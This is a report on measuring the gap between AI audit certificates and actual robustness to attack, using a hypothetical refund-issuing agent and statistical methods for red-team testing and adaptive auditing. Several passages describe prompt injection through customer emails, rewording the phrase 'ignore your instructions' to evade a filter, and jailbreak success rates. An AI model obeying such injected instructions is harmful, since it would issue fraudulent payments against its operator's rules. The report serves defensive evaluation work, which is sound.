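# Measuring the gap between passing an AI audit and withstanding attack

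## What AI audits certify and what adversarial robustness means

An AI audit is an assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. Audits vary in what the auditor examines, but many end in a short public statement, such as a certificate, that buyers, regulators and insurers rely on because they cannot examine the system themselves. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps to its required behaviour when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. A system can pass its audit and still fail under attack, and researchers can measure the gap between passing an audit and withstanding attack. The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems apply only from December 2027, so much of the evidence comes from older security certification, including the Common Criteria scheme for IT products and the scans that payment-card companies require of merchants.

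### What a certificate can be about

A certificate is a document stating that a named product, process or organisation met a standard at a given time. In AI, it may cover how an organisation manages its AI work, a product's documents and controls, or the product's behaviour in tests. People easily confuse these, and only tested behaviour bears directly on whether the product can withstand attack.

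ISO/IEC 42001, the main example of a management standard, sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work (ISO/IEC, 2023). The organisation determines the scope of that system, according to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An accredited certification body audits the organisation in two stages, issues the certificate and returns for periodic surveillance, according to DQS, a company that sells such certification. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the certifiers, and the iTeh Standards catalogue lists its rules on audit time, recertification, suspension and withdrawal. An organisation can go through this procedure correctly and receive an accurate certificate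 without anyone having attacked any of its models.

EU officials do not treat this certificate as a substitute for their own requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards says the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 are not aligned with the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 publication from the Commission's research arm, the JRC, this is because existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, whereas the Act addresses the risks AI products pose to people.

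A conformity assessment is the usual procedure for checking a product's documents and controls. In it, the provider or an outside body shows that the product meets legal requirements. Under the AI Act, these requirements cover risk management, data, logging, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other things. A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must prove that the product falls short. The JRC expects the standards to require tests that risk controls work, so the provider's file should contain more than paperwork. But it doubts that any standard can prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system, so a good deal depends on which tests the provider chooses.

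Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" to mean withstanding both ordinary disturbances, such as a new X-ray machine that changes the look of a hospital's images, and deliberate attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act separates the two. The Act's robustness requirement concerns unintentional errors, faults and inconsistencies, while deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity. A provider could therefore document its product's robustness thoroughly, in the legal sense, and cover nothing that an attacker would try. The paper also notes that the Act's duties apply to entire systems, while most of the research tests models alone.

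A claim about tested behaviour is narrower and more concrete, namely that a system failed at a measured rate under specific attacks. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models this way before release. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), they found safety issues that the developers then addressed. Such tests usually produce a report but no certificate, and most robustness figures in the research literature also have no official standing.

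### Who assesses, and what they can see

Who carries out an assessment depends on its type. Management certificates come from paid certification bodies, whose auditors read policies and records and interview staff. Under the AI Act, conformity assessments are done by the provider or by a notified body, depending on the product. A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to do these assessments. Technical documentation is central in both cases. Behavioural tests may come from the company's own testers, contractors, government institutes or academics with no relationship to the company.

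A company's own staff can see everything but have a stake in the result. Outside auditors may have no such stake, but they often have too little access to judge the risk. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

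Three terms for access recur in this literature, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain what each allows:

- **Black-box access:** the auditor can only send queries and observe the outputs.
- **White-box access:** the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and gradients (how its output shifts as the input changes). This permits stronger attacks and further training of the model as a test.
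- **Outside-the-box access:** the auditor can read internal material such as code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results, and can aim tests at likely weak points.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument. Queries can reveal real failures, but finding none may mean either that the system is sound or that the auditor lacked the means to build an attack that would have worked. An attacker who has stolen the weights is not limited in this way.

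### Adversarial robustness in two examples

The classic case is an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to a category. The attacker takes a picture that the model classifies correctly and adds a small change, often too faint for a person to notice, to make the model misclassify it. For a model *f*, a picture *x* with true label *y*, and a change δ, the attack succeeds if *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y* while the size of δ stays within a limit ε. A common limit is ε = 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by at most 8.

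Suppose a shop uses a language-model agent to read customer emails and issue refunds, and requires it to refund only goods that have been returned. A customer hides an instruction in an email to refund an order that was never returned. If the agent issues the refund, the attack has succeeded, even if the agent's reply looks polite and sensible.

Whether either system is robust depends on the threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants. In the usual test of an image classifier, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its defences, but can alter only the input picture. The dishonest customer knows nothing about the refund assistant's internals, can write anything in an email, and wants a payment. The threat model also includes an attack budget, which limits the tries, time, money or size of change to the input that the attacker may use. For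 the classifier, the budget is ε and the computing effort; for the refund assistant, it might be fifty emails before the shop blocks the account.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the system fails, so it depends on which attempts or cases are counted. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, with a defence that shows the model attacked pictures during training. The model correctly classified 84.22% of clean test pictures and 49.43% under attack with ε = 8/255. The second figure is the robust accuracy, a share of all test pictures. They reported an attack success rate of 41.31%, which counts only pictures the model classified correctly before the attack. It is the 34.79-point drop in accuracy divided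 by 84.22. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% would instead give a failure rate of 50.57%.

The confusion is worse with language models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that the "attack success rate" in studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests) is the share of attack *goals* met, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An email that fools the refund assistant 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of fooling it at least once in 50 tries, and a 98% chance in 392 tries.

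The number 392 comes from a real comparison, in which researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method on a version of Meta's Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival method. They had sampled 392 responses per request for their own method and one for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues then tested a smaller Llama 2 model by sending plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. With fifty responses per request, at a setting that makes the output more random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier survey had reported 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods on that model. The two figures come from different judges, so the comparison is rough, but repeated sampling alone evidently achieves much of what a jailbreak does.

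The judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a failure, can also introduce error. If it correctly flags a fraction TPR of true failures and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of harmless responses, a system with true failure rate α will have an average measured failure rate of TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each fail half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Their measured failure rates are 60% and 46% only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on their outputs.

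An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Suppose the shop installs a filter that blocks any email containing the phrase "ignore your instructions". A tester who replays a fixed list of old attacks, most of which use that phrase, will record a large improvement. But an attacker who knows about the filter will reword the phrase. The tester correctly measured the success rate of the old attacks, but not how well the filter works against attackers who adapt to it.

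### Measured rates and mathematical guarantees

Claims of robustness come in two logical forms, and different evidence refutes each. Jung and Szyller give the example of "90% robust accuracy" with ε = 4/255. This is an empirical claim, a rate measured with particular attacks on particular images. To refute it, a critic has to show a clearly worse rate on comparable images at the same ε, typically by finding a better attack. A single image that fools the model is not enough, because the claim already allows for one failure in ten.

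An average of this sort can also hide very weak spots. To look for them, Jung and Szyller chose 1% of the training pictures, picking ones that seemed likely to be fragile, and trained the model with deliberately wrong labels on these "canaries". They then tested whether a small change to a canary would make the model return to the true label. This worked for 91.10% of the canaries whose false label the model had learned, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 36.82% for the same model. The gap needs careful interpretation because the canaries were selected for fragility, and pushing a model back towards a correct answer may be easier than pushing it away from one. The result doesn't contradict the published average, but it shows that the average is a poor guide to the worst cases.

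A mathematical certificate guarantees that, for a given input *x*, no change within the limit alters the model's answer, so *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every δ of size at most ε. One counterexample inside the limit refutes it. Some methods calculate bounds on everything the model could output for inputs in that range. Others add random noise to the input many times, take the most frequent answer and derive a guarantee that holds with high probability. Jung and Szyller found no counterexample inside the certified range for either approach, but such guarantees have practical limits, including that they cover only the kind of change they define. This kind of certificate is unrelated to one from an audit firm, and nobody can produce it for the refund assistant by reading the shop's policies.

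### Why a pass does not imply robustness

The fullest attempt to set out what a robustness audit should contain is *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, October 2026), a review of 74 studies selected from 2,890 records. It defines a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain stated acceptable behaviour, under specified conditions and according to stated criteria. It defines an audit as an assessment of whether the available evidence supports such a claim within a defined scope. A robustness test is therefore one piece of the evidence that an audit assesses.

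Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements from the 74 studies and put them to 128 practitioners, then added one more, on outside components and suppliers, in response to the practitioners' comments. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because roughly four in five respondents had three years' experience or less in assessing robustness, and few people will object to statements such as "check data quality". The researchers caution that nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits, so there is no evidence that following them makes an audit better at finding weaknesses. The definitions are still useful because they show how much a bare "pass" leaves out.

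A pass applies only to the version of the system that the auditor examined. Developers often change models, instructions and surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate during the audit can become misleading within days or weeks. A pass also covers only the parts that the auditor examined. If the auditor examined the shop's language model but not the refund tool or the mail filter, the result does not extend to the complete assistant that customers write to.

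An audit result rests on one set of tests. Robustness covers every attack that the threat model allows, but an auditor can run only some of them. For an image classifier, a mathematical certificate can sometimes rule out every allowed attack on a particular image. For an agent that reads free text, the possible attacks are practically unlimited. An assistant may correctly refuse a thousand fraudulent emails in English, but the next customer can write in Welsh or put the fraudulent instruction in an attached photograph of a receipt.

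## Define the gap so that it can be measured

Suppose the shop's refund assistant has a certificate that reads "assessed for robustness against manipulation: pass". No experiment could contradict that statement. If a customer gets a fraudulent refund with a doctored photograph of a receipt, the provider can reply that the assessment didn't cover photographs, or that every system fails now and then. Before measuring anything, a researcher has to rewrite the certificate as a claim that an attack could refute.

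### From a certificate to a testable claim

The rewritten claim has to fill in each part of the definition by Owotogbe and colleagues: system, behaviour, conditions and acceptance criterion. Their example concerns an ordinary disturbance. An image classifier must keep a stated minimum accuracy when the test pictures carry random noise of a stated severity, and evidence about noise does not carry over to blur or fog. For deliberate attacks, the conditions are the threat model and its attack budget. The refund assistant's claim might look like this:

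- System and version: the assistant as released on 3 March, including the language model, its instructions, the mail filter and the refund tool.
- Required behaviour: it issues no refund unless the warehouse has logged the return.
- Threat model: a customer with a genuine order who can write any text in an email and read the replies, but knows nothing about the internals.
- Attack budget: up to 50 emails per order.
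- Acceptance threshold: at most 2% of attacked orders end in a false refund.

Few certificates contain all of this. The researcher has to reconstruct the missing parts from the scope statement, the technical documentation and any public report, and should record which parts are reconstructions. What the audit left out matters as much as what it covered. Owotogbe and colleagues want an audit's scope to list "justified exclusions". Without such a list, nobody can tell afterwards whether the auditor left out the photographs on purpose or forgot them.

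### The robustness gap of one system

With the claim written down, the robustness gap is a subtraction:

G(A,b) = a(A,b) − c

The gap is a(A,b) − c, where A is the class of attacker, b is the attacker's budget, a(A,b) is the measured attack success rate, and c is the rate claimed in the certificate. Suppose c is 2%, and testers pose as dishonest customers on 200 orders, send up to 50 emails about each, and obtain false refunds on 24. Then a is 12% and the gap is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error that depends on the number of orders. A negative gap means the system did better in the test than the claimed rate.

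Both rates must count the same thing. If the certificate's 2% referred to single emails, and each email succeeded independently, an order attacked with 50 emails would have a 1 − 0.98^50 = 64% chance of ending in a false refund. The measured 12% would then be 52 points below the rate the certificate implies, instead of 10 points above it. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluating language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against combining success rates for one attempt, many attempts and long conversations into one robustness curve unless the attacks, judges and sampling rules are the same.

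The independence formula is only a rough guide. Fifty near-copies of one email tend to fail together, while an attacker who learns from every refusal may do better than the formula predicts. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore recommend choosing a series of budgets before the test and reporting success at each one. A researcher who sees the results first can pick the budget that gives the most striking gap.

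Reporting a series also shows how early the system breaks. The example certificate covers any number of emails up to 50, so a success rate of 5% after ten emails would already exceed its 2%. It would also be more serious than the same rate after 50. Jung and Szyller make a similar distinction for image classifiers. They treat a failure as more severe if a smaller change to the picture causes it, and they measure separately how widely failures occur.

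A large positive gap is good evidence against the certificate, but a gap near zero may only mean that the testers were weak.

The nearest published metric is the "Resilience Gap" in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which covers eight open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download. The metric is the share of acceptable responses to harmful requests without a jailbreak, minus the share when the same requests are made with one. This isolates the harm that the jailbreak adds, but it measures the system against its own behaviour without an attack. If a system responds acceptably 60% of the time without an attack and 58% of the time with one, its Resilience Gap is only 2 points, although it fails in 42% of attacked cases. If its certificate claimed a failure rate of at most 5%, G would be 37 points.

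### When the certificate states no threshold

G is undefined until the measurer picks a value for c. This is a practical problem under the AI Act, which requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity but, as Owotogbe and colleagues observe, gives no operational specification for an audit. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes a wider problem in which standards have multiplied but organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance.

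*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, lists "Threshold Underspecification" among its accuracy gaps. The label applies when a provider has measured something but set no absolute level for acceptance, when it makes a relative claim such as "better than baseline", or when its threshold covers the model but not the rest of the system. A relative claim can still supply a value for c, but only if someone can attack the baseline system with the same attackers and budget.

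The choice of c can determine the conclusion. Given the refund assistant's measured 12%, a researcher who reads a bare "pass" as a promise of no false refunds sets c at 0 and reports a gap of 12 points. Another finds a tolerance of 5% in the provider's risk file and reports a gap of 7 points. A third reasons that the shop could absorb losses on 15% of attacked orders and concludes that the assistant did 3 points better than its certificate required. None of them has made an error. Each should fix c before testing, give the reason for it, and publish a(A,b) as well as the gap, so that readers who prefer another threshold can recalculate the gap.

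### The false-pass rate across many systems

A regulator or insurer usually cares about a whole certification scheme and needs to know how many of the systems that passed are weak. The false-pass rate is the share of passed systems that fall below a stated level of robustness, which has to be the same for all of them. If each system were judged against its own certificate, a provider that claimed a 50% failure rate and delivered 45% would look better than one that claimed 1% and delivered 4%.

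Suppose 200 systems enter an audit and 60 of them are not robust. The auditors fail 36 of those 60 (60%) and pass the other 24. They also wrongly fail 14 of the 140 robust systems (10%) and pass the other 126. So 150 systems pass, and 24 of them are not robust, which makes the false-pass rate 24/150, or 16%.

It is easy to mistake this for the share of weak systems that pass, which is 24/60, or 40%. That figure describes how well the auditors catch weak systems. The 16% is the risk to a buyer who picks a certified system at random, and it also depends on how many weak systems applied. If *w* is the share of applicants that are weak, *s* the share of weak systems that the auditors stop, and *f* the share of robust systems that they wrongly fail, the false-pass rate is

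*w*(1 − *s*) / [*w*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*)]

The table keeps the same auditors, with *s* at 60% and *f* at 10%, and changes only the applicants.

| Weak systems among 200 applicants | Weak systems that pass | Robust systems that pass | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (10%) | 8 | 162 | 4.7% |
| 60 (30%) | 24 | 126 | 16.0% |
| 100 (50%) | 40 | 90 | 30.8% |
| 140 (70%) | 56 | 54 | 50.9% |

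An audit that gives buyers decent protection in a mature market can therefore be little better than a coin toss in a market where most products are weak. A low false-pass rate is also poor evidence of good auditing, since the auditors in the top row are no better than those in the bottom row. With 60 weak applicants, the auditors would have to reject at least 54 (90%) to bring the rate below 5%.

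A researcher can estimate the false-pass rate by attacking a random sample of the systems that passed, without access to any that failed. To estimate *s* and *f*, the researcher must also know which of the failed systems were weak.

### The effect of certification

Neither G nor the false-pass rate shows whether certification makes products more secure. That effect is the difference between the attack success rate a product would have had without certification and the rate it has with it:

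E(A,b) = a₀(A,b) − a₁(A,b)

A study can observe only one of these rates for a given product, so it has to estimate the other from comparable products. That estimate could be biased, because firms that seek certificates may have been more careful from the start.

Of the 200 invented systems, 16% of the 150 that passed are weak, compared with 72% (36 systems) of the 50 that failed. The auditors sorted the systems without changing any of them, so E is zero for every system. Sorting helps buyers, but a simple comparison of the two rates could make it seem that certification made the systems stronger.

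Certification can also improve a product that still misses its certified rate. Suppose the refund assistant would have given false refunds on 40% of attacked orders, but the provider fixed enough weaknesses while preparing for the audit to reduce this to 12%. The effect of certification is then 28 percentage points, although the assistant still exceeds its certified rate of 2% by 10 points. A critic of the certificate and a defender of the scheme could both correctly cite this product. The effect is negative if certification leads to more false refunds, for instance because a shop trusts the certificate and stops checking refunds by hand.

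### Five causes of a gap

The remedy for a gap depends on its cause. For example, widening the audit's scope will not help if the auditor saw the flaw and didn't report it. The table lists five causes, illustrates each with the refund assistant, and gives a study design that can detect it.

| Cause | Example | Study design that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the scope | The shop's live chat uses the same refund tool, but the auditor assessed only email | Compare the target of evaluation with the product in use, then attack the parts left out |
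| Outside the threat model | The customer attaches a doctored photograph, and the auditor assumed text only | Attack the certified version with a stronger attacker or a larger budget |
| Present but missed | A request in Welsh gets past the filter, and the auditor tried only English | Give auditors a system with seeded flaws and count how many they find |
| Introduced by a later change | The shop replaces the language model in June | Run the same attacks on the certified version and the current one |
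| Seen and not reported | The auditor's notes record a false refund that the report omits | Back-check the auditor's measurements and compare the notes with the report |

Researchers can separate several of these causes by repeating the attacks and changing one condition at a time. In the invented example, the certified version fails on 12% of orders under the certificate's own threat model. The rate rises to 19% if the attacker may also attach photographs, and to 24% if the live chat is opened as well. Today's version of the assistant fails on 27% under those same conditions. Of the 25-point gap between that rate and the claimed 2%, 10 points were already present under the certificate's own conditions, 7 come from the threat model, 5 from the scope and 3 from later changes. The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps, since photographs may work better through chat than by email.

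Only the 10 points contradict the certificate as written. The other 15 are failures that the certificate did not cover, although a buyer who read "pass" may not have known that. The researcher cannot use further attacks to determine how much of the 10 points comes from flaws the auditor missed and how much from flaws the auditor concealed, because the assistant behaves identically in both cases. Separating them requires the auditor's records or an independent repeat of the audit.

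Seeded flaws have a related weakness, because an auditor who knows that the system is a test has every reason to report any flaw they find. The exercise therefore measures skill but provides little evidence of candour. After a real incident, investigators can in principle uncover any of the five causes if they obtain the certified version and the audit file, but they start from a known failure and so cannot determine how common such failures are. Comparing the security records of certified and uncertified products provides an estimate of the effect of certification but does not identify the causes.

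Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose someone invents a new way of hiding instructions in plain text a month after the audit. The product has not changed and the threat model allowed any text, so the flaw counts as present but missed, even though no auditor could reasonably have found it. A study that judges auditors by the flaws they missed should therefore record when each attack became public.

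### A "gap percentage" computed from documents

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to put a number on the gap between compliance and security, but it measures none of the quantities above. It reviews three documents line by line: the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, the AI and data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. It reports a "Compliance-Security Gap Percentage" for each and concludes that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed.

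Five researchers read the documents independently and noted every "security concern", which they defined as a recommendation or policy that could compromise security if someone implemented it as written. They scored each concern for probability, from 1 to 5, and severity, from 1 to 4, and combined the scores into a risk level. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset that prioritized the most serious concerns. The final list has 136 concerns. The researchers agreed closely on what to flag, with reliability coefficients between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that they applied the definition consistently, but not that the flagged passages lead to successful attacks.

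The percentage is the share of the reviewers' concerns that they rated as high or extremely high risk, which the formula counts as "unaddressed". For the NIST framework, that share is 69.23%. The calculation leaves out threats that the framework handles well, because the reviewers listed only problems.

Measured this way, the gap can change in odd ways. If NIST fixed every minor problem on the list and left the serious ones alone, the gap would rise to 100%. If the reviewers found another 50 trivial ambiguities, the gap would fall even though the framework hadn't changed.

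The published percentages also don't match the published counts. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* lists 78 concerns for NIST, 19 of them extremely high and 30 high, so 62.8% are high or extremely high. A later passage gives 56.41%. The same calculation gives 60.7% for ALTAI, where the paper reports 75%, and 63.3% for the ICO toolkit, where it reports 80%. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the paper's written rule rates a likely event of moderate severity as high, while its risk matrix rates it as medium. The percentages calculated from the counts are within three points of one another, so they give little support to the claim that the ICO toolkit has the largest gap.

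The review is more useful as a list of defects in wording. Of the 78 NIST concerns, 32 are processes that the framework does not fully define and 20 are ambiguous specifications. Madhavan and colleagues point to undefined "acceptable limits" and to "regular tracking" with no stated frequency. Both phrases leave c blank, and an auditor could use such examples to find where two organisations might both claim to comply while doing quite different things. They also fairly note that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were never meant as security standards, and that problems begin when organisations use them as such.

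But the reviewers did not attack any systems, so they could not measure a success rate or calculate G. They also did not sample audited products to find a false-pass rate, or compare products with and without compliance to estimate its effect. A careful company might follow a vague clause better than a careless one follows a precise clause. The team acknowledges much of this in *Security-First AI Governance* (2025), its slides for a workshop in Venice, which describe the results as "design-stage risks, not deployment audits".

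The same slides open with the claim that 55 AI security breaches in 2023 involved compliant systems, which would be real evidence about such systems if true. The paper also gives the number 55, but as an increase in AI-related breaches, and does not mention whether the organisations complied with anything. The headline of a news article the paper lists as a source refers to 55 "AI incidents" in part of that year.

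## Decide how much testing the conclusion needs

Suppose testers send the refund assistant 300 fraudulent emails and never obtain a false refund. The measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. An assistant that fails on one email in 200 would still handle all 300 without a failure about 22% of the time. The conclusions a researcher can draw depend on how many emails the testers sent and how they chose them.

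### What a clean test rules out

If a system fails on each try independently with probability *p*, it gets through *n* tries without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%. With any higher failure rate, the system would get through all *n* tries less than one time in twenty. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* uses for side effects in small medical trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. After 300 tries without a failure, the upper limit is about 1%.

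*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the same rule works for published test sets. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that refuses them all has an upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, on its failure rate. That may be good enough for a common, minor failure, but not for a rare and catastrophic one. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would pass every AdvBench prompt 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

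Attackers also rarely stop at one try. If each email has a 1% chance of fooling the assistant, an attacker with 100 independent tries succeeds at least once 63% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that such an attacker succeeds at most 5% of the time, testers would have to show that a single email succeeds at most about 0.05% of the time. That takes about 5,800 attack emails without a single success, and the number grows in proportion to the attacker's number of tries.

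It is often better to count the unit that the claim is about. The 2% limit in the refund assistant's certificate applies to attacked orders, so testers can support it with 149 attacked orders and no false refunds, since 0.98^149 is just under 5%. At 50 emails per order, they still send about 7,450 emails, but they no longer need to assume that emails about the same order are independent.

If the testers want to allow for one false refund, they need 236 orders, and they have to decide this in advance. If they plan for 149 orders, see one false refund, and then continue to 236, an assistant with a true rate of 2% has two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

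### Why real attacks are not independent tries

Because attackers learn from each refusal, Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as a single trial, however many messages it contains. A second trial has to start over with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. If one expert sends 100 emails about one order and fails, *n* is 1, and the 95% upper limit on the success rate of such campaigns is 95%.

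Automated tests have a different problem, because many of their prompts are near-copies, which provide less evidence than independent prompts. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 300 clean emails are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur warns that this correction is rough and recommends modeling the clustering for the final figure.

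The 63% calculation also assumes that every try has the same chance of success. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to word a fraudulent request, of which 100 always fool the assistant and the rest never do, so the average success rate is 1%. A tester who sends 100 emails, each with a wording picked at random, has a 63% chance of fooling the assistant at least once. That chance falls to 1% if the tester picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times, while an attacker who has learned which wordings work needs only one email.

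Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this kind of unevenness in data on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance of at least one successful jailbreak rose with repeated attempts as quickly as the formula for independent tries predicts. The average success rate across requests rose much more slowly for most models, because some requests had a tiny chance of success on any one attempt. Putting the average single-attempt rate into the formula would therefore overstate the share of requests that eventually succeed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the ranking of two attacks reversed depending on how testers arranged their attempts.

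Averages are least informative about the worst case. One way to study it is to measure how likely each query is to cause a failure, instead of recording a single pass or fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They fitted a line through the ten riskiest queries, after a logarithmic transformation, to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and the simulated attackers did not adapt.

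Without that assumption, a clean test places no limit on the failure rate elsewhere. Kaur argues that all the failures could lie in a region that the test almost never samples but real use reaches constantly, which is the kind of region an attacker looks for.

A failed attack is also stronger evidence that a system is sound if the attack usually breaks weak systems and rarely breaks sound ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. Suppose a red-team campaign, in which testers play the attacker, breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. If it fails against the refund assistant, the odds that the assistant is weak fall to a ninth of what they were, because (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of sound systems, the odds fall only to two thirds of what they were. To measure the real rates, testers have to run the campaign on systems they already know to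 be weak or sound. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them.

### An audit that can stop at any time

Good testers follow up whatever looks promising and stop when they have seen enough, but ordinary statistical tests don't allow either. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that allows both. The auditor first sets a performance threshold *q* and a minimum subgroup size ε. A "failure mode" is a subgroup that makes up at least ε of the system's inputs and on which the system's average score is below *q*. With *q* at 90% and ε at 5%, emails about partly returned orders would be a failure mode if they make up at least 5% of the shop's emails and the refund assistant handles fewer than 90% of them correctly.

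The audit then tests two opposing hypotheses. The model's null is that no failure mode exists. The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failure mode within a budget of *m* test cases, and that every subgroup it picks from then on will be below *q*. Evidence against the model's null counts against the system. Evidence against the auditor's null means that the system has passed this particular audit. The procedure is as follows:

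1. The auditor picks a subgroup that looks weak, using all the results so far.
2. The auditor draws a test case at random from that subgroup and scores the system's response.
3. The auditor updates a running total, which starts at 1. The multiplier is the probability of this result if the subgroup's accuracy were some value below *q*, divided by its probability if the accuracy were exactly *q*.
4. If the total reaches 1/α, the auditor stops and reports a failure mode. Here α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, so for 5% the total has to reach 20.
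5. After *m* cases, the auditor also keeps a second total, which grows when the system answers correctly. If this one reaches 1/α first, the system passes.

Each update works like a bet. Suppose the auditor bets that the assistant handles only 70% of emails about partly returned orders correctly. A wrong response multiplies the total by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a correct one multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 7/9. An invented run might go like this:

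| Email | Response | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 7/9 | 0.78 |
| 2 | Wrong | 3 | 2.33 |
| 3 | Correct | 7/9 | 1.81 |
| 4 | Wrong | 3 | 5.44 |
| 5 | Correct | 7/9 | 4.23 |
| 6 | Correct | 7/9 | 3.29 |
| 7 | Wrong | 3 | 9.88 |
| 8 | Wrong | 3 | 29.64 |

The auditor can stop after the eighth email and reject the model's null. If the assistant's true accuracy were exactly 90%, the average multiplier would be 0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the bet would be fair. At any higher accuracy, the auditor would lose on average. This kind of running total is called an e-process. If the null is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the auditor chooses to stop, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Both limits hold even if the auditor switches subgroups after every result.

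Passing takes longer than failing. Suppose that, after the first *m* cases, the auditor bets on an accuracy of 97%. Each correct response multiplies the second total by 0.97/0.9, or about 1.08, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.3. The total reaches 20 after 40 correct responses in a row, and each mistake adds about 16 to the number of correct responses needed. With a budget of 40 cases, a pass takes at least about 80 emails, compared with the eight that exposed the failure. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do usefully better by starting before the budget runs out, because the strategy might still find a failure mode at the last moment.

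The basic version requires the auditor to guess in advance how bad the failure mode is. One refinement estimates this from earlier results. Another splits the stake across different starting points, so an auditor who takes a while to find the weak spot does not lose everything in the early rounds.

Zhou and colleagues tried these versions on 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated whether a system answered each one correctly, and in some runs made it worse at chemistry. The automated auditor wasn't told about this weakness. It trained a small neural network on the results so far to predict which questions the system would get wrong, and then tested those. The version with both refinements detected the weakness most often, and the adaptive auditors clearly outperformed those that followed a fixed plan. Some audits reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. An auditor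 given the weakness's location at the start needed 15 to 25.

They also audited a real language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The pipeline's labels matched those of human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in its 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%, and 11 categories were below the 83% threshold. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The version with both refinements again needed the fewest notes, apart from an auditor that had been told which categories were weak.

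### What a pass in an adaptive audit proves

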